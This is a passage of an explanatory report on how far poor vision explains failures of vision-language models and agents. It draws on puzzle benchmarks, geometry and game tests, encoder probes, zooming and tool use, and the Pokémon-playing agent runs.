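Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on samples of 50 or 100 tasks. They divided each solution into four steps: reading the example images, inferring the rule, reading the test image, and applying the rule to it. They assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

| Puzzles and method | Tasks | Solved | Misread examples | Inferred wrong rule | Misread test image | Misapplied rule |
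|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, in one go | 50 | 6 | 38 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions | 50 | 13 | 22 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Bongard-LOGO, in one go | 100 | 62 | 25 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions | 100 | 73 | 10 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 in one go | 50 | 12 | 29 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5's own descriptions | 50 | 18 | 22 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions | 50 | 41 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

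When the models worked in one go, 103 of their 120 failures, or 86%, began with a misreading. The paper reports about 80%. Descriptions reduced misreadings on all three sets of puzzles, which supports the claim that the gains came largely from better perception.

On Mini-ARC, misreadings fell by 15, from 39 to 24, but GPT-4o solved only 7 more puzzles. Its reasoning errors rose by 8, from 5 to 13. The most likely explanation is that it would have failed many of the misread puzzles anyway, because it made reasoning errors once it read them correctly.

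Attributing each failure to the earliest error has a weakness. Perception comes before reasoning, so when a model misreads a puzzle, the analysis doesn't show whether it could have found the rule. The count of perception errors therefore includes every misread puzzle that the model would have failed even with a correct reading.

Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model did. A model that has settled on a wrong rule may describe the picture to fit that rule, and a reader will mistake the bad reasoning for a misreading of the picture. Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, describe practical problems with this kind of analysis. Different studies use different categories, annotators disagree, and the work takes so long that researchers usually examine a single model, which soon goes out of date.

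### Why shares of blame need not add up

Suppose a model reads half of all puzzles correctly and, independently, reasons correctly about half. It must do both to solve a puzzle, so it solves 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of them.

| Reads correctly? | Reasons correctly? | Share of puzzles | Outcome | Earliest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 25% | Solved | None |
| No | Yes | 25% | Failed | Perception |
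| Yes | No | 25% | Failed | Reasoning |
| No | No | 25% | Failed | Perception |

Perfect sight alone would raise the score to 50%, and so would perfect reasoning alone. Both together would raise it to 100%. Either improvement alone would prevent a third of the failures, and preventing the last third would require both. The percentage of failures "due to" poor sight therefore depends on what "due to" means. Poor sight is present in two thirds of the failures, but fixing it alone would prevent only one third.

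When researchers attribute each failure to its earliest error, perception accounts for two thirds of the failures and reasoning for one third, even though the model is equally bad at both. Attributing each failure to its last error instead would swap the shares.

The Mini-ARC results with descriptions look almost exactly like this example. GPT-4o read 26 of the 50 puzzles without a recorded misreading and solved 13 of those. Of its 37 failures, 24 (65%) were attributed to perception, about what two equal weaknesses would produce. In the results without descriptions, GPT-4o read only 11 of the 50 puzzles without a misreading and solved 6 of those, so its perception was weaker than its reasoning. If it had reasoned equally well about the puzzles it misread, perfect perception would have raised its score on this sample from 12% to about 55%, while perfect reasoning would have raised it only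 to 22%. Eleven puzzles is a small basis for this estimate, and the misread puzzles were probably harder in other ways too. But Wang and colleagues' main conclusion still holds for models working in one go, though less strongly than the 86% suggests.

If an agent reads correctly with probability p and reasons correctly with probability r, perfect sight adds (1 − p) × r to its success rate. For an agent that misreads one task in five, perfect sight would raise the score from 40% to 50% if it reasons correctly half the time, and from 76% to 95% if it reasons correctly 95% of the time. In the second case, perfect sight would remove about four fifths of the agent's failures. So as reasoning improves, poor vision accounts for a larger share of an agent's failures, unless vision improves at a similar pace.

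### Asking separate questions about the picture

Chung and colleagues wanted to sort errors without having to read the model's reasoning. Their benchmark, MATHLENS, contains 926 textbook-style geometry problems. Each starts as a formal list of facts, for example that angle DFB measures 65 degrees. Software uses the list to produce a new diagram and a text that states the same facts. It also produces the problem, worded so that the model needs either the diagram or the text to solve it. It then turns the facts into about seven simple two-choice questions per problem, such as which of two angles measures 50 degrees.

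A model then takes three tests: simple questions about the diagram, the problem given as text, and the full problem, given as a diagram. If it fails the full problem and the simple questions but solves the text version, the failure counts as one of perception. If it fails the full problem and the text version but answers the simple questions, the failure counts as one of reasoning. It may also fail all three. Some models pass the first two tests and still get the full problem wrong, and Chung and colleagues put these failures in a separate category, "multimodal-specific".

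Comparing scores on text and diagrams gives an estimate of what sight costs each model, much like oracle perception:

| Model | From text | From diagram | Difference, in points | Difference as share of diagram failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.9% | 33.2% | 5.7 | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 39.1% | 10.0 | 16% |
| o3 | 74.5% | 61.4% | 13.1 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 82.3% | 72.7% | 9.6 | 35% |
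| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 84.1% | 64.4% | 19.7 | 55% |

All these models are at least a year old, but their results fit the pattern the arithmetic predicts. Reading the facts as text would fix about one in eleven of the weakest reasoner's failures and more than half of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

The same models seem to see better when judged by the simple questions. These fall into ten types, such as whether two lines are parallel, and o3 scored between 92.8% and 100% on each. Yet it lost 13 points when it had to use the diagram. One possible reason is that small errors add up. If a model reads each of seven facts with 95% reliability, and the errors are independent, it gets all seven right only 0.95^7 ≈ 70% of the time. Each question also has only two options, so a blind guess is right half the time and a score of 95% overstates how much the model can see.

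The simple questions also show which part of the diagram matters, for example by asking whether angle ABC or ABD measures 50 degrees. In the full problem, the model has to work out which of a dozen marks to read. Difficulty with this step may account for some of the multimodal-specific failures, which made up a growing share of the remaining errors as perception and reasoning improved. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that the category could include trouble finding the right part of the diagram. An agent on a crowded screen also has to find the relevant button, and a test that points to the button would not detect trouble finding it.

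Another result makes it harder to separate seeing from reasoning. Some of the models in the study became better at questions about diagrams after extra training on written reasoning, without any images. One version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 68.1% to 82.3% at reading the sizes of angles and from 69.1% to 79.1% at identifying triangles. Chung and colleagues found that the newly correct answers contained more passages in which the model wrote "wait" and reconsidered. Apparently the image vectors contained enough information all along, and the model had stopped using them too early. If so, some errors that look like poor vision come from careless use of the image, which better reasoning can correct.

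### Reading the board and knowing the rules

In board games, it is easier than in most tasks to tell a failure to see from a failure to reason, because the correct board and the legal moves are both known with certainty. *Seeing Without Understanding*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, uses games such as chess to separately test the abilities to read the board, apply the rules, and simulate what a move would lead to.

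When the models misread a board, they tended to shift neighboring pieces together in the same direction. An error like this can leave every piece correctly identified and correctly placed relative to its neighbors, but on the wrong square. A test that checked only which pieces were present would miss the error, but a move to a particular square would fail.

The models also broke the rules on boards that they had read perfectly. They were much better at checking whether a completed move had been legal than at predicting whether a future move would be possible. Neither larger versions of the models nor step-by-step instructions fixed these problems. So a correct description of the board would have removed one source of errors and left at least two others.

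Other game benchmarks have found vision to be the lesser problem. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models in multiplayer games, asked them about the positions of objects, the direction each player faced and the state of the game in 400 labeled images from each game. It found that the models read the scenes well enough to support strategic decisions. That finding applies to those games, whose images are simpler than most computer screens.

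*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) compares models with each other instead. It ranked 13 models by how accurately they extracted the state of a game and by how well their strategies worked. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. It was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that the two abilities are largely independent. Thirteen models are too few to support that conclusion, since by a standard approximation the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.26 to 0.75. Even if the two abilities were unrelated across models, each model would still need both to win.

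### Does ARC-AGI-3 test sight at all?

The latest ARC benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, seems like a natural test of whether general agents can see. It consists of small, unfamiliar games with no instructions, so the player must find out what the colored shapes do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Scores depend on efficiency, and an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline on a level earns a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more. When *ARC-AGI-3* appeared in early 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the games used to test commercial models.

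By September, OpenAI had announced that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure and reports 62.7% for the same model in the foundation's standard harness. Because the game is made of colored shapes, the 37-point gap might suggest that one harness helped the model see.

Poor vision cannot explain a model's failure on ARC-AGI-3 if the model receives the game as text. People play in a browser and see a colored picture. For software, ARC Prize's *Game Schema* specifies that each frame arrives as structured text, a grid of up to 64 by 64 integers from 0 to 15. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) confirms that in the official harness each action returned only a text representation of the frame. A model playing this way needs no vision encoder.

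The two harnesses differ in what information they keep between actions. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories instead of discarding their oldest parts. OpenAI had found in July that these two changes raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. In the earlier harness, the model lost its hidden reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again.

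ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The headline scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels, but the gap is nearly as large when both are set to "max" (62.7% against 98.6%) and much larger when both are set to "low" (17.5% against 98.0%). So the headline gap concerns memory, and neither score shows how well GPT-6 Astra would play from a picture.

*ARC-AGI-3* argues that frontier models were never limited by their ability to take in the frames. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a specialized harness and 97.1% with one, so it could evidently play through the existing text format. But a harness built by hand for such games may contain code that picks out the objects and so does some of the perception for the model.

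### When "perception" includes the rules

Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception determines success on ARC-AGI-3. The study gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. When the model received the grid as integers, it spent 200 to 300 actions bumping into walls and never finished. When it received a rendered image of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. Adding a written breakdown of the scene reduced this to 12, and also letting the model write code reduced it to 6, compared with about 10 for a person.

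If this holds up, it is an argument for vision, since the model understood the layout much better from a picture than from numbers. But Banwait ran each version once, on one level, with one model, and GPT-6 Astra has since achieved a nearly perfect score using number grids. Larger comparisons would be easy to run, because the benchmark doesn't prescribe how a harness presents its frames. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists images, symbolic grids, summaries of objects and records of changes as options. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) gives its agent every frame both as text and as an image, but doesn't compare the two.

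Banwait also attributes 72% of the points that an agent lost on the public games to "perceptual misinduction". This is the share of points lost on levels that the agent never completed, 29.3 out of 40.6. Banwait read the records of those levels and concluded that perception was the cause. In one example, the agent declared a game unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more. The term covers any wrong belief about what an object is or does, but an agent can see every cell of a grid correctly and still be wrong about what a red square does when touched, because the picture doesn't show it. The agent has to touch the square and draw a conclusion, which most people would call reasoning.

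The remedy also mixes help with seeing and help with reasoning. Banwait's software adds a briefing to each frame that separates measured facts from guesses. Some of the facts are perceptual, such as which cells belong to one shape, but others, such as "reachable in 6 steps", come from a search for a path. In a separate test on a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and finished in 6 actions with a briefing on the objects' roles and the game's mechanics. This briefing included the rules the model was supposed to discover, though Banwait takes the result as proof that planning was never the problem.

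A more direct way to measure how much the briefing helps is to compare two runs of Banwait's agent, which scored 59.4% on the public games without the briefing and map and 63.5% with them. Even this four-point difference is uncertain, because there was only one run of each and other settings may have differed.

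## What do current models still fail to see, and why?

Answering a short question about a single picture takes little planning, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from misreading the image than it would be in a game. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlindTest, a test of this kind modeled on eye exams. Its seven tasks are saying whether two circles overlap, naming the circled letter in a word, and counting the crossings of two bent lines, overlapping rings, nested squares, the rows and columns of a grid, and the colored routes between two stations on a simple subway map.

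Four leading models of the time averaged 58%. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%, compared with an expected human score of 100%. The models could read the word and recognize the circle when each appeared alone. They made mistakes when shapes touched, overlapped or stood close together, and most improved when the experimenters spread the shapes out, some to nearly 100%.

OpenAI's launch results for GPT-6 Astra do not include BlindTest, and neither does the comparison of frontier models that Kimi, a Chinese AI developer, published in July 2026. Newer, harder tests give a better idea of what has changed.

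### Puzzles for children

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) tests models on 388 visual puzzles of 22 types. The researchers took examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. Two experts checked each answer. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%, while the best model in the original study, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%.

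| Type of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow tangled lines to their ends | 90% | 13% | 32% | 9% |
| Solve a maze | 95% | 30% | 15% | 8% |
| Find two identical figures | 80% | 15% | 9% | 6% |
| Count stacked blocks, some hidden | 100% | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 68% | 68% | 19% |

The models did worst on questions that require tracing a line, comparing shapes that are hard to name, or picturing a solid object. They did better on patterns whose rule can be stated in a few words.

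Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that consistently outscored the 3-year-olds, and it scored about 20 points below the 6-year-olds. The comparison with adults is more reliable, because 20 points is only four questions on this version and all the children came from one school population.

By July, models scored close to adults when they could write and run Python programs to process the pictures, which the models in the original study could not do. Kimi reports scores of 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for Kimi K3. Without tools, Kimi K3 scores only about 55%, according to *ResVision* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). So of the 36 points between Gemini 3 Pro in January and Kimi K3 in July, roughly 31 seem to come from the tools and 5 from the model, although the two Kimi K3 scores come from different set-ups.

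Models have more room for improvement on ZeroBench, a set of 100 questions chosen in 2025 because the models of the time could not answer them. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 each solved 23 without tools, even with five attempts per question. Many of the questions require calculation as well as close inspection, so the scores don't measure vision alone.

### Notes, counts and distances

Sheet music is a good test of exact reading because a note's height on the staff determines its pitch, and a reader who misjudges the height can rarely work out the pitch from context. If a page is 297 mm tall with 7 mm staves, and its image is 2,000 pixels tall, neighboring notes differ in height by about 6 pixels, less than a fifth of a 32-pixel patch.

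OpenAI tested its models on transcribing printed string quartets. The metric is 1 minus a scaled measure of the edits needed to correct the model's transcription, so a perfect transcription gets 1. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 and GPT-6 Astra 0.84, which means the scaled error fell by about 80% in one model generation. OpenAI doesn't explain what produced the improvement. The improvement shows that a model can learn to read a dense and unforgiving notation, but a musician would still need to check a transcription that scored 0.84 before performing from it.

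Counting has improved less. Roboflow's *Claude Fable 5 for Vision* (2026) reports that the model passed all 14 tasks on understanding objects but only 3 of 10 on counting them. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a cheaper model, passed 7 of the same 10. Ten tasks is a small sample, and Roboflow sells the specialized object detectors it recommends instead. But recent models also often miscount on CountQA, a larger academic test. Zhan and colleagues gave four of them 400 of its questions, and the models answered between 60% and 72% correctly.

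Model rankings also depend heavily on the test. In its developer's table, Kimi K3 performs close to the best proprietary models, but Roboflow's *Gemini 3.1 Pro vs Kimi K3* ranks it 53rd of 73 models.

Distances in a scene are harder to judge than distances on a page, because two objects can be close together in a photograph but far apart in the room. *CueClash* (2026) finds that frontier models judge spatial relations largely by where objects appear in the image. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 85.7% of 600 questions correctly from the image. It scored 95.5% when it received the objects' coordinates on the ground instead of the image, a form of oracle perception.

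The ten-point gap overstates how much poor vision lowers the score here. Some of the errors came from vague terms, since people can disagree about what counts as "near". When the questions stated numerical thresholds, the score from the image rose to 93.2%, and more than half of the errors disappeared. With coordinates and numerical definitions, the model scored 99.0%. The gap of about six points between those two scores is a better estimate of the effect of poor vision.

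### Detail that the encoder blurs

Some misreadings start in the vision encoder. Zhan and colleagues examined the encoder of Qwen3.8, in which each visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels. They trained simple linear decoders to reconstruct the original pixels from the tokens. The decoders recovered broad patterns well and fine ones badly. They could explain half of the variation in a pattern that repeated 0.77 times per token, or once every

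32 / 0.77 ≈ 42 pixels

and less than half in most finer patterns. In a second test, the experimenters took stripes that repeated twice per token and swapped the light and dark ones. They measured the change by cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors pointing the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The swap moved the vectors from the encoder's first stage by 1.42 but the final tokens by only 0.07. To the language model, the two patterns looked nearly the same.

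One photograph in the paper shows how this can change an answer. It contains a 63-pixel-wide shoe with four white stripes. At the original size, the stripes repeat about twice per token, and the model counts three. When the experimenters enlarge the whole photograph by a factor of four, the stripes repeat about once every two tokens, and the model counts four.

The 42-pixel cutoff is not a hard limit on what a model can see, because a linear decoder finds only information stored in a simple form. These models can often read much smaller text perfectly well. Blur also does not explain every failure. On the BlindTest task of counting how many times two lines cross, the 2024 models did about equally well on images of 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels.

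### Detail that the language model does not use

A second possibility is that the encoder's output contains the answer but the language model fails to extract it. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer directly from the encoder's vectors. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes for two small open models on tasks about overlapping circles and crossing lines, and the probes were right at least 99.47% of the time.

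Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in a current model. They placed between 6 and 20 small shapes in a strip ten tokens wide. A probe read the correct number of shapes from the tokens every time. The full model counted correctly at least 93% of the time when there were fewer shapes than tokens, 27% of the time when there were ten shapes, and never when there were more.

As the model counted, its attention moved along the strip by about one token per number. With 18 shapes in 12 tokens, its attention reached the tenth token by the count of 15 and stayed there. The model seems to have counted token positions as if each held one shape.

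Probes can make an encoder look better than it is, though. The strip with 20 shapes contains more ink than the strip with 6, so a probe trained on such strips could learn to estimate the number from the total ink without distinguishing any two shapes. A probe is also trained to answer only one question, while the language model must find the relevant facts among everything else in the picture. So the experiments show that the tokens differ in ways that reveal the answer, but not that a general model could easily have read it from them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) also argues that models overlook information their encoders provide.

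Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation for the failures on BabyVision, arguing that models lose shapes when they turn them into words. In one example, Gemini 3 Pro described the "shoulder" and "neck" of several puzzle pieces at length and then chose the wrong piece. If words were the main obstacle, models that can draw their answers should do better, so the team adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which could trace a path or circle a difference. The best generator solved 18.3%, and none solved a single maze. These are different models doing a somewhat different test, so the result doesn't refute the explanation. But models that write code, which is also a kind of language, have since reached 90% on the original puzzles. Success may depend on whether the language gives the model exact access to the pixels.

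More reasoning can recover some of the unused detail, as it did for the geometry diagrams in MATHLENS. Kimi K3, with tools for inspecting the picture, scored 58% on BabyVision at low reasoning effort and 81% at maximum effort. But in 2024, models that reasoned at length did no better on BlindTest than ordinary ones.

### What captions leave out

Many vision encoders learn from pictures paired with captions. Training pulls the vector for a picture toward the vector for its own caption and away from those of other captions. With a caption such as "a dog asleep on a sofa", training rewards the encoder for registering the dog and the sofa, but not for recording how far the dog's tail is from the edge of the cushion, because the caption doesn't mention it.

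Encoders trained this way should be good at recognizing things that people name and poor at exact geometry. This fits Claude Fable 5's perfect score on understanding objects and its low score on counting them. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) is a more controlled comparison. It showed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models pictures of grids whose filled cells were either text symbols or plain squares, and asked them to copy out the grid. The F1 score falls when a model misses a filled cell or reports one that isn't there. All three scored far higher with text, by 34 points for Gemini and 54 for Claude. Gemini's gap was smaller only because it also copied the text less accurately.

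Part of this difference may come from how the pictures are drawn. The text version has a symbol for every cell, even the empty ones, so a model can count along a row. The pictures show empty cells as blank gaps between squares, which people would also find harder to count.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also point out that the encoder in these designs usually processes the picture without using the question, so it can't devote more of its vectors to the two circles the question is about. A person who hears the question first would look straight at the gap between the circles.

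The evidence for the caption explanation is still indirect, and the probes' high scores suggest that encoders trained mainly on natural images keep more geometric information than the explanation predicts. The best test would be to train two models that differ only in whether the encoder learned from captions or learned to reproduce exact positions.

### Expectations that override the picture

The shoe with four stripes comes from VLMsAreBiased, a test based on *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025). The test alters familiar things to contradict what a model has learned about them. The shoe's logo normally has three stripes, so "three" is a sensible guess for anyone who can't see them clearly.

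Blur and expectation therefore combine to cause errors, and enlarging the picture helps to separate their effects. A model that guesses only because the stripes are blurred should answer correctly once they are clear. Zhan and colleagues found that enlargement raised Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score on this test from 62% to 75%, but Kimi K3's only from 46% to 49%. When Kimi K3 could also inspect enlarged regions next to the whole picture, it still got about 40% wrong. Some of those errors probably come from expectations that persist even when the stripes are clear, though parts of the enlarged pictures may still have been too coarse.

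*BTS* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's expectations: ask it the same question with the image removed. The change in the probability of an answer y can then be expressed as

log₂ [p(y with image) / p(y without image)]

This is called pointwise mutual information. Suppose a model without the image gives "three" a probability of 0.90 and "four" 0.02, and with the image gives them 0.60 and 0.35. The value is about −0.6 for "three" and +4.1 for "four". The image was strong evidence for "four", but the model still answers "three" because it started out so sure. (The numbers are invented.)

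A program can use the comparison to favor answers that the image supports, but this requires running the language model a second time for each token. The program shouldn't remove expectations altogether, since most such shoes do have three stripes, and knowing that helps the model read a blurred logo on an ordinary shoe.

### Do models know when they have misread?

A model that recognizes its own misreadings could zoom in or ask for help. *VB* (2026) tests models on what is visible in an image and lets them decline to answer. On 300 questions, GPT-5 declined 78 times, Claude Opus 4.5 18 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 times. GPT-5 declined most often but scored 0.625 overall, compared with 0.727 for Gemini, which declined least often.

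These counts show that models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, but not whether they decline the right questions. An agent that declines a quarter of the time is useful only if it would have gotten most of those questions wrong. Measuring that requires making the model answer the questions it declined and checking how often it is wrong.

*TRAPSBench* (2026) concludes that vision-language models encode the need for restraint but fail to express it. If so, the problem resembles the one with counting, where useful information inside the model doesn't reach the answer. This would be fairly good news, because training a model to report a signal it already has should be easier than creating the signal.

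A harness could also check the model's answers from outside by asking the same question about the picture at two sizes and looking again if the answers differ. This would flag the shoe, since the model counts three stripes at one size and four at the other. The harness could also remove the image and treat an answer that barely changes as a warning, unless the question can be answered from general knowledge. Neither check catches a model that makes the same mistake every time.

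### Why zooming helps

Enlarging a picture increases the number of tokens the encoder uses for each part of it, but adds no information about the scene. If one token covers 32 by 32 pixels, enlarging the picture fourfold in width and height means each token covers only 8 by 8 of the original pixels, so 16 tokens represent what one did before. A crop does the same for one region and leaves out the rest.

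The BabyVision scores that Zhan and colleagues report for two models show how much difference this makes:

| How the model sees the picture | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the original size | 47% | 55% |
| With a tool that returns enlarged crops | 57% | 59% |
| Once, with the whole picture enlarged | 71% | 74% |
| Enlarged, with each crop shown beside the whole picture | 78% | 81% |

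Enlarging the whole picture once helped more than letting the model choose where to zoom. One reason is that a crop on its own loses its position in the original picture. The encoder assigns positions starting from the crop's own corner, and removing the surroundings changes the vectors for the same object. The model correctly located an enlarged crop in the original picture 40% to 48% of the time. Showing the crop and the whole picture together raised this to 72%.

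Enlarging images helps more on BabyVision than on most tests. Averaged over 29 tests, many of which depend more on knowledge than on small details, it added only 0.7 to 2.7 points. It barely changed CountQA scores, and it lowered Kimi K3's score on WorldVQA, a test of world knowledge, by almost 8 points. It also increased the average prompt for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from about 1,400 tokens to 3,350.

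Besides enlarging an image, a program can subtract one picture from another to reveal the differences, follow a colored line pixel by pixel, or count separate regions of the same color. The model has to choose a suitable method, but the program then measures the pixels exactly. Anthropic's test set-up for the model Claude Mythos Preview combined cropping with a Python environment that included two standard image libraries, according to *Section 6* of an independent summary of the company's results.

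Kimi tested five models with and without Python on ZeroBench and on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. A ZeroBench question counts as solved if any of five attempts is correct.

| Model | ZeroBench, no code | ZeroBench, with code | CharXiv, no code | CharXiv, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 23% | 46% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 41% | 84.8% | 91.3% |
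| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 41% | 84.1% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 35% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17% | 34% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

Letting models run Python code roughly doubled every score on ZeroBench and removed between 29% and 48% of the errors on CharXiv. Python also does arithmetic, so not all of this gain comes from better vision.

Tools help less when the missing fact can't be measured in the picture. In *CueClash*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% from the image alone, 86.0% when it had to use tools first, and 86.5% with exact pixel measurements. The model had difficulty working out depth from a flat picture, and more precise measurements of the picture don't solve that.

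The time these methods take also matters for an agent. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, Kimi K3 took an average of 249 seconds per question with a single look and 274 seconds with enlargement and crops. Most of the delay comes from reasoning rather than zooming, but an agent can't spend four minutes reading a picture carefully at each of several hundred steps.

### Which limits have lasted?

Lost resolution looks like an engineering limit. Developers can reduce the loss by using more tokens for each picture, and newer models need less help from tools. One example is ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate controls on crowded professional screens. Python tools raised scores on it by 15 to 25 points, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, another page of the independent summary, and brought Claude Mythos Preview to 92.8%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra later scored 92.7% without tools.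 The jump in reading sheet music suggests that developers can also train models to read exact notation.

The gap between the visual information in the encoder's vectors and what appears in the model's answers has lasted longer. Probes found it in small models in 2024 and in Qwen3.8 in December 2026. But models do better with extra reasoning, so the gap looks more like the result of an incomplete skill than a fixed property of the design.

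Models have improved least on crowded scenes. In 2024, they could count separate circles but not overlapping ones. Roboflow described almost the same pattern in June 2026, when models counted a few separate objects reliably but failed with clutter and occlusion. The methods that worked on other vision problems have also done little to stop models from reporting what they expect instead of what a picture clearly shows, or to help them judge depth from a single view. A robot unpacking a box of parts has to count overlapping objects and judge depth, but an agent filling in forms seldom has to do either.

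## What did the Pokémon runs show about sight?

Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, tests an agent's sight, memory and reasoning over a long task without requiring quick reactions. The player explores a map seen from above, trains creatures for battle, wins eight badges and crosses a cave called Victory Road to reach the final opponents. A person takes about 25 hours to finish. Since early 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have played Red and related games, sometimes for months, and often on livestreams that show the model's written reasoning. When a model gets stuck, viewers can look for signs that it misread the screen, forgot something or drew a wrong conclusion.

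### What each harness supplied

David Hershey of Anthropic built the harness for the Claude stream. The harness gave Claude a screenshot with the walkable tiles marked, along with some text from the game's memory, which stores exact values such as the player's position. Claude could also name a tile on the screen and have the software walk the player there. In earlier versions, a second copy of Claude criticized the first one's play.

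Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, gave Gemini more help. His description of the harness, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), lists a screenshot with a grid, data from the game's memory, and a text map that filled in as the model explored. Separate copies of Gemini planned routes, solved boulder puzzles, and reviewed the main model's play every 25 turns. Zhang asked viewers not to treat the two streams as a direct comparison.

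| Run | Picture | Text from game memory | Help with navigation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude stream, Red | Screenshot with walkable tiles marked | Yes | Automatic walking to a tile on screen | Opus 4.7 finished in May 2026 |
| Gemini stream, Blue | Screenshot with grid | Yes, in more detail | Text map, route planner, boulder-puzzle planner | Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in May 2025 |
| Anthropic's test, FireRed | Screenshot only | No | None | Fable 5 finished by June 2026 |

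Blue is almost identical to Red, and FireRed is a 2004 remake with more detailed graphics.

In spring 2025, models needed this help badly. An independent tester put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 in nearly the same harness, with walkable and blocked tiles marked in different colors. In the bedroom where the game begins, the models usually mistook the bed or a plant for the staircase and headed for it. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before they came across the real stairs.

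### Playing from text

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Blue after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept improving the harness. A second run, with the harness held fixed, took 406.5 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains that the model struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so the harness had to translate the necessary information into text. For one portion of the game, Zhang removed the images, and the model did roughly as well.

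This is close to an oracle-perception test, and it shows that good text could replace the picture in that portion of the game. The text gave the model what a player would normally get by looking, so the test doesn't show that the game requires no sight. It also suggests that poor sight was only one of Gemini's problems. Even with the text, the second run took about 16 times as long as a person would, partly because of time spent waiting for the model to respond. The report also describes a memory problem, in which the model tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans as the record of past play grew well beyond 100,000 tokens.

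In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to cut down a particular tree to progress, but it couldn't tell that tree apart from the ones around it. Gemini didn't have to recognize such trees by sight, because its harness read their positions from the game's memory and labeled them. Close observers of the streams say Gemini was also ahead because it had memorized more of the game's walkthrough.

A harness can handle so much of the perception that the player hardly needs vision. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Jev, which is not a language model, finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of choices. Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

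But text from game memory can be incomplete. In a later run of Pokémon Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro got stuck on a puzzle because the data it received did not record which boulders had fallen. It escaped by looking at the screenshot, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*. Gemini also estimated opponents' health from the on-screen bars. Within a year, it had gone from doing about as well without screenshots to using them to correct its text. By spring 2026, it had also finished a Pokémon game without the text map and the specialized planners, though it could still write its own programs to find routes.

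### Where Claude Opus 4.5 lost its time

Claude Opus 4.5, which began playing Red in late 2025, could find doors and recognize important buildings and characters much better than its predecessors. But it still often missed objects in plain view when it was looking for something else. It spent about 8,000 steps circling a gym looking for an opening and walked past the tree it needed to cut. In an underground hideout, it had correctly identified that its goal lay to the right, but it spent another 9,000 steps near two left-pointing floor arrows that led to the only way forward.

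These two delays account for 17,000 of the roughly 29,000 steps that Opus 4.5 took to reach Silph Co., an office tower. They look mostly visual, since a caption listing the tree or the arrows would probably have ended them. But once Opus 4.5 gave up looking for an opening, it could spot the tree it had walked past minutes earlier. Its expectations seem to have affected which parts of the picture it used, much as they do for the shoe with four stripes.

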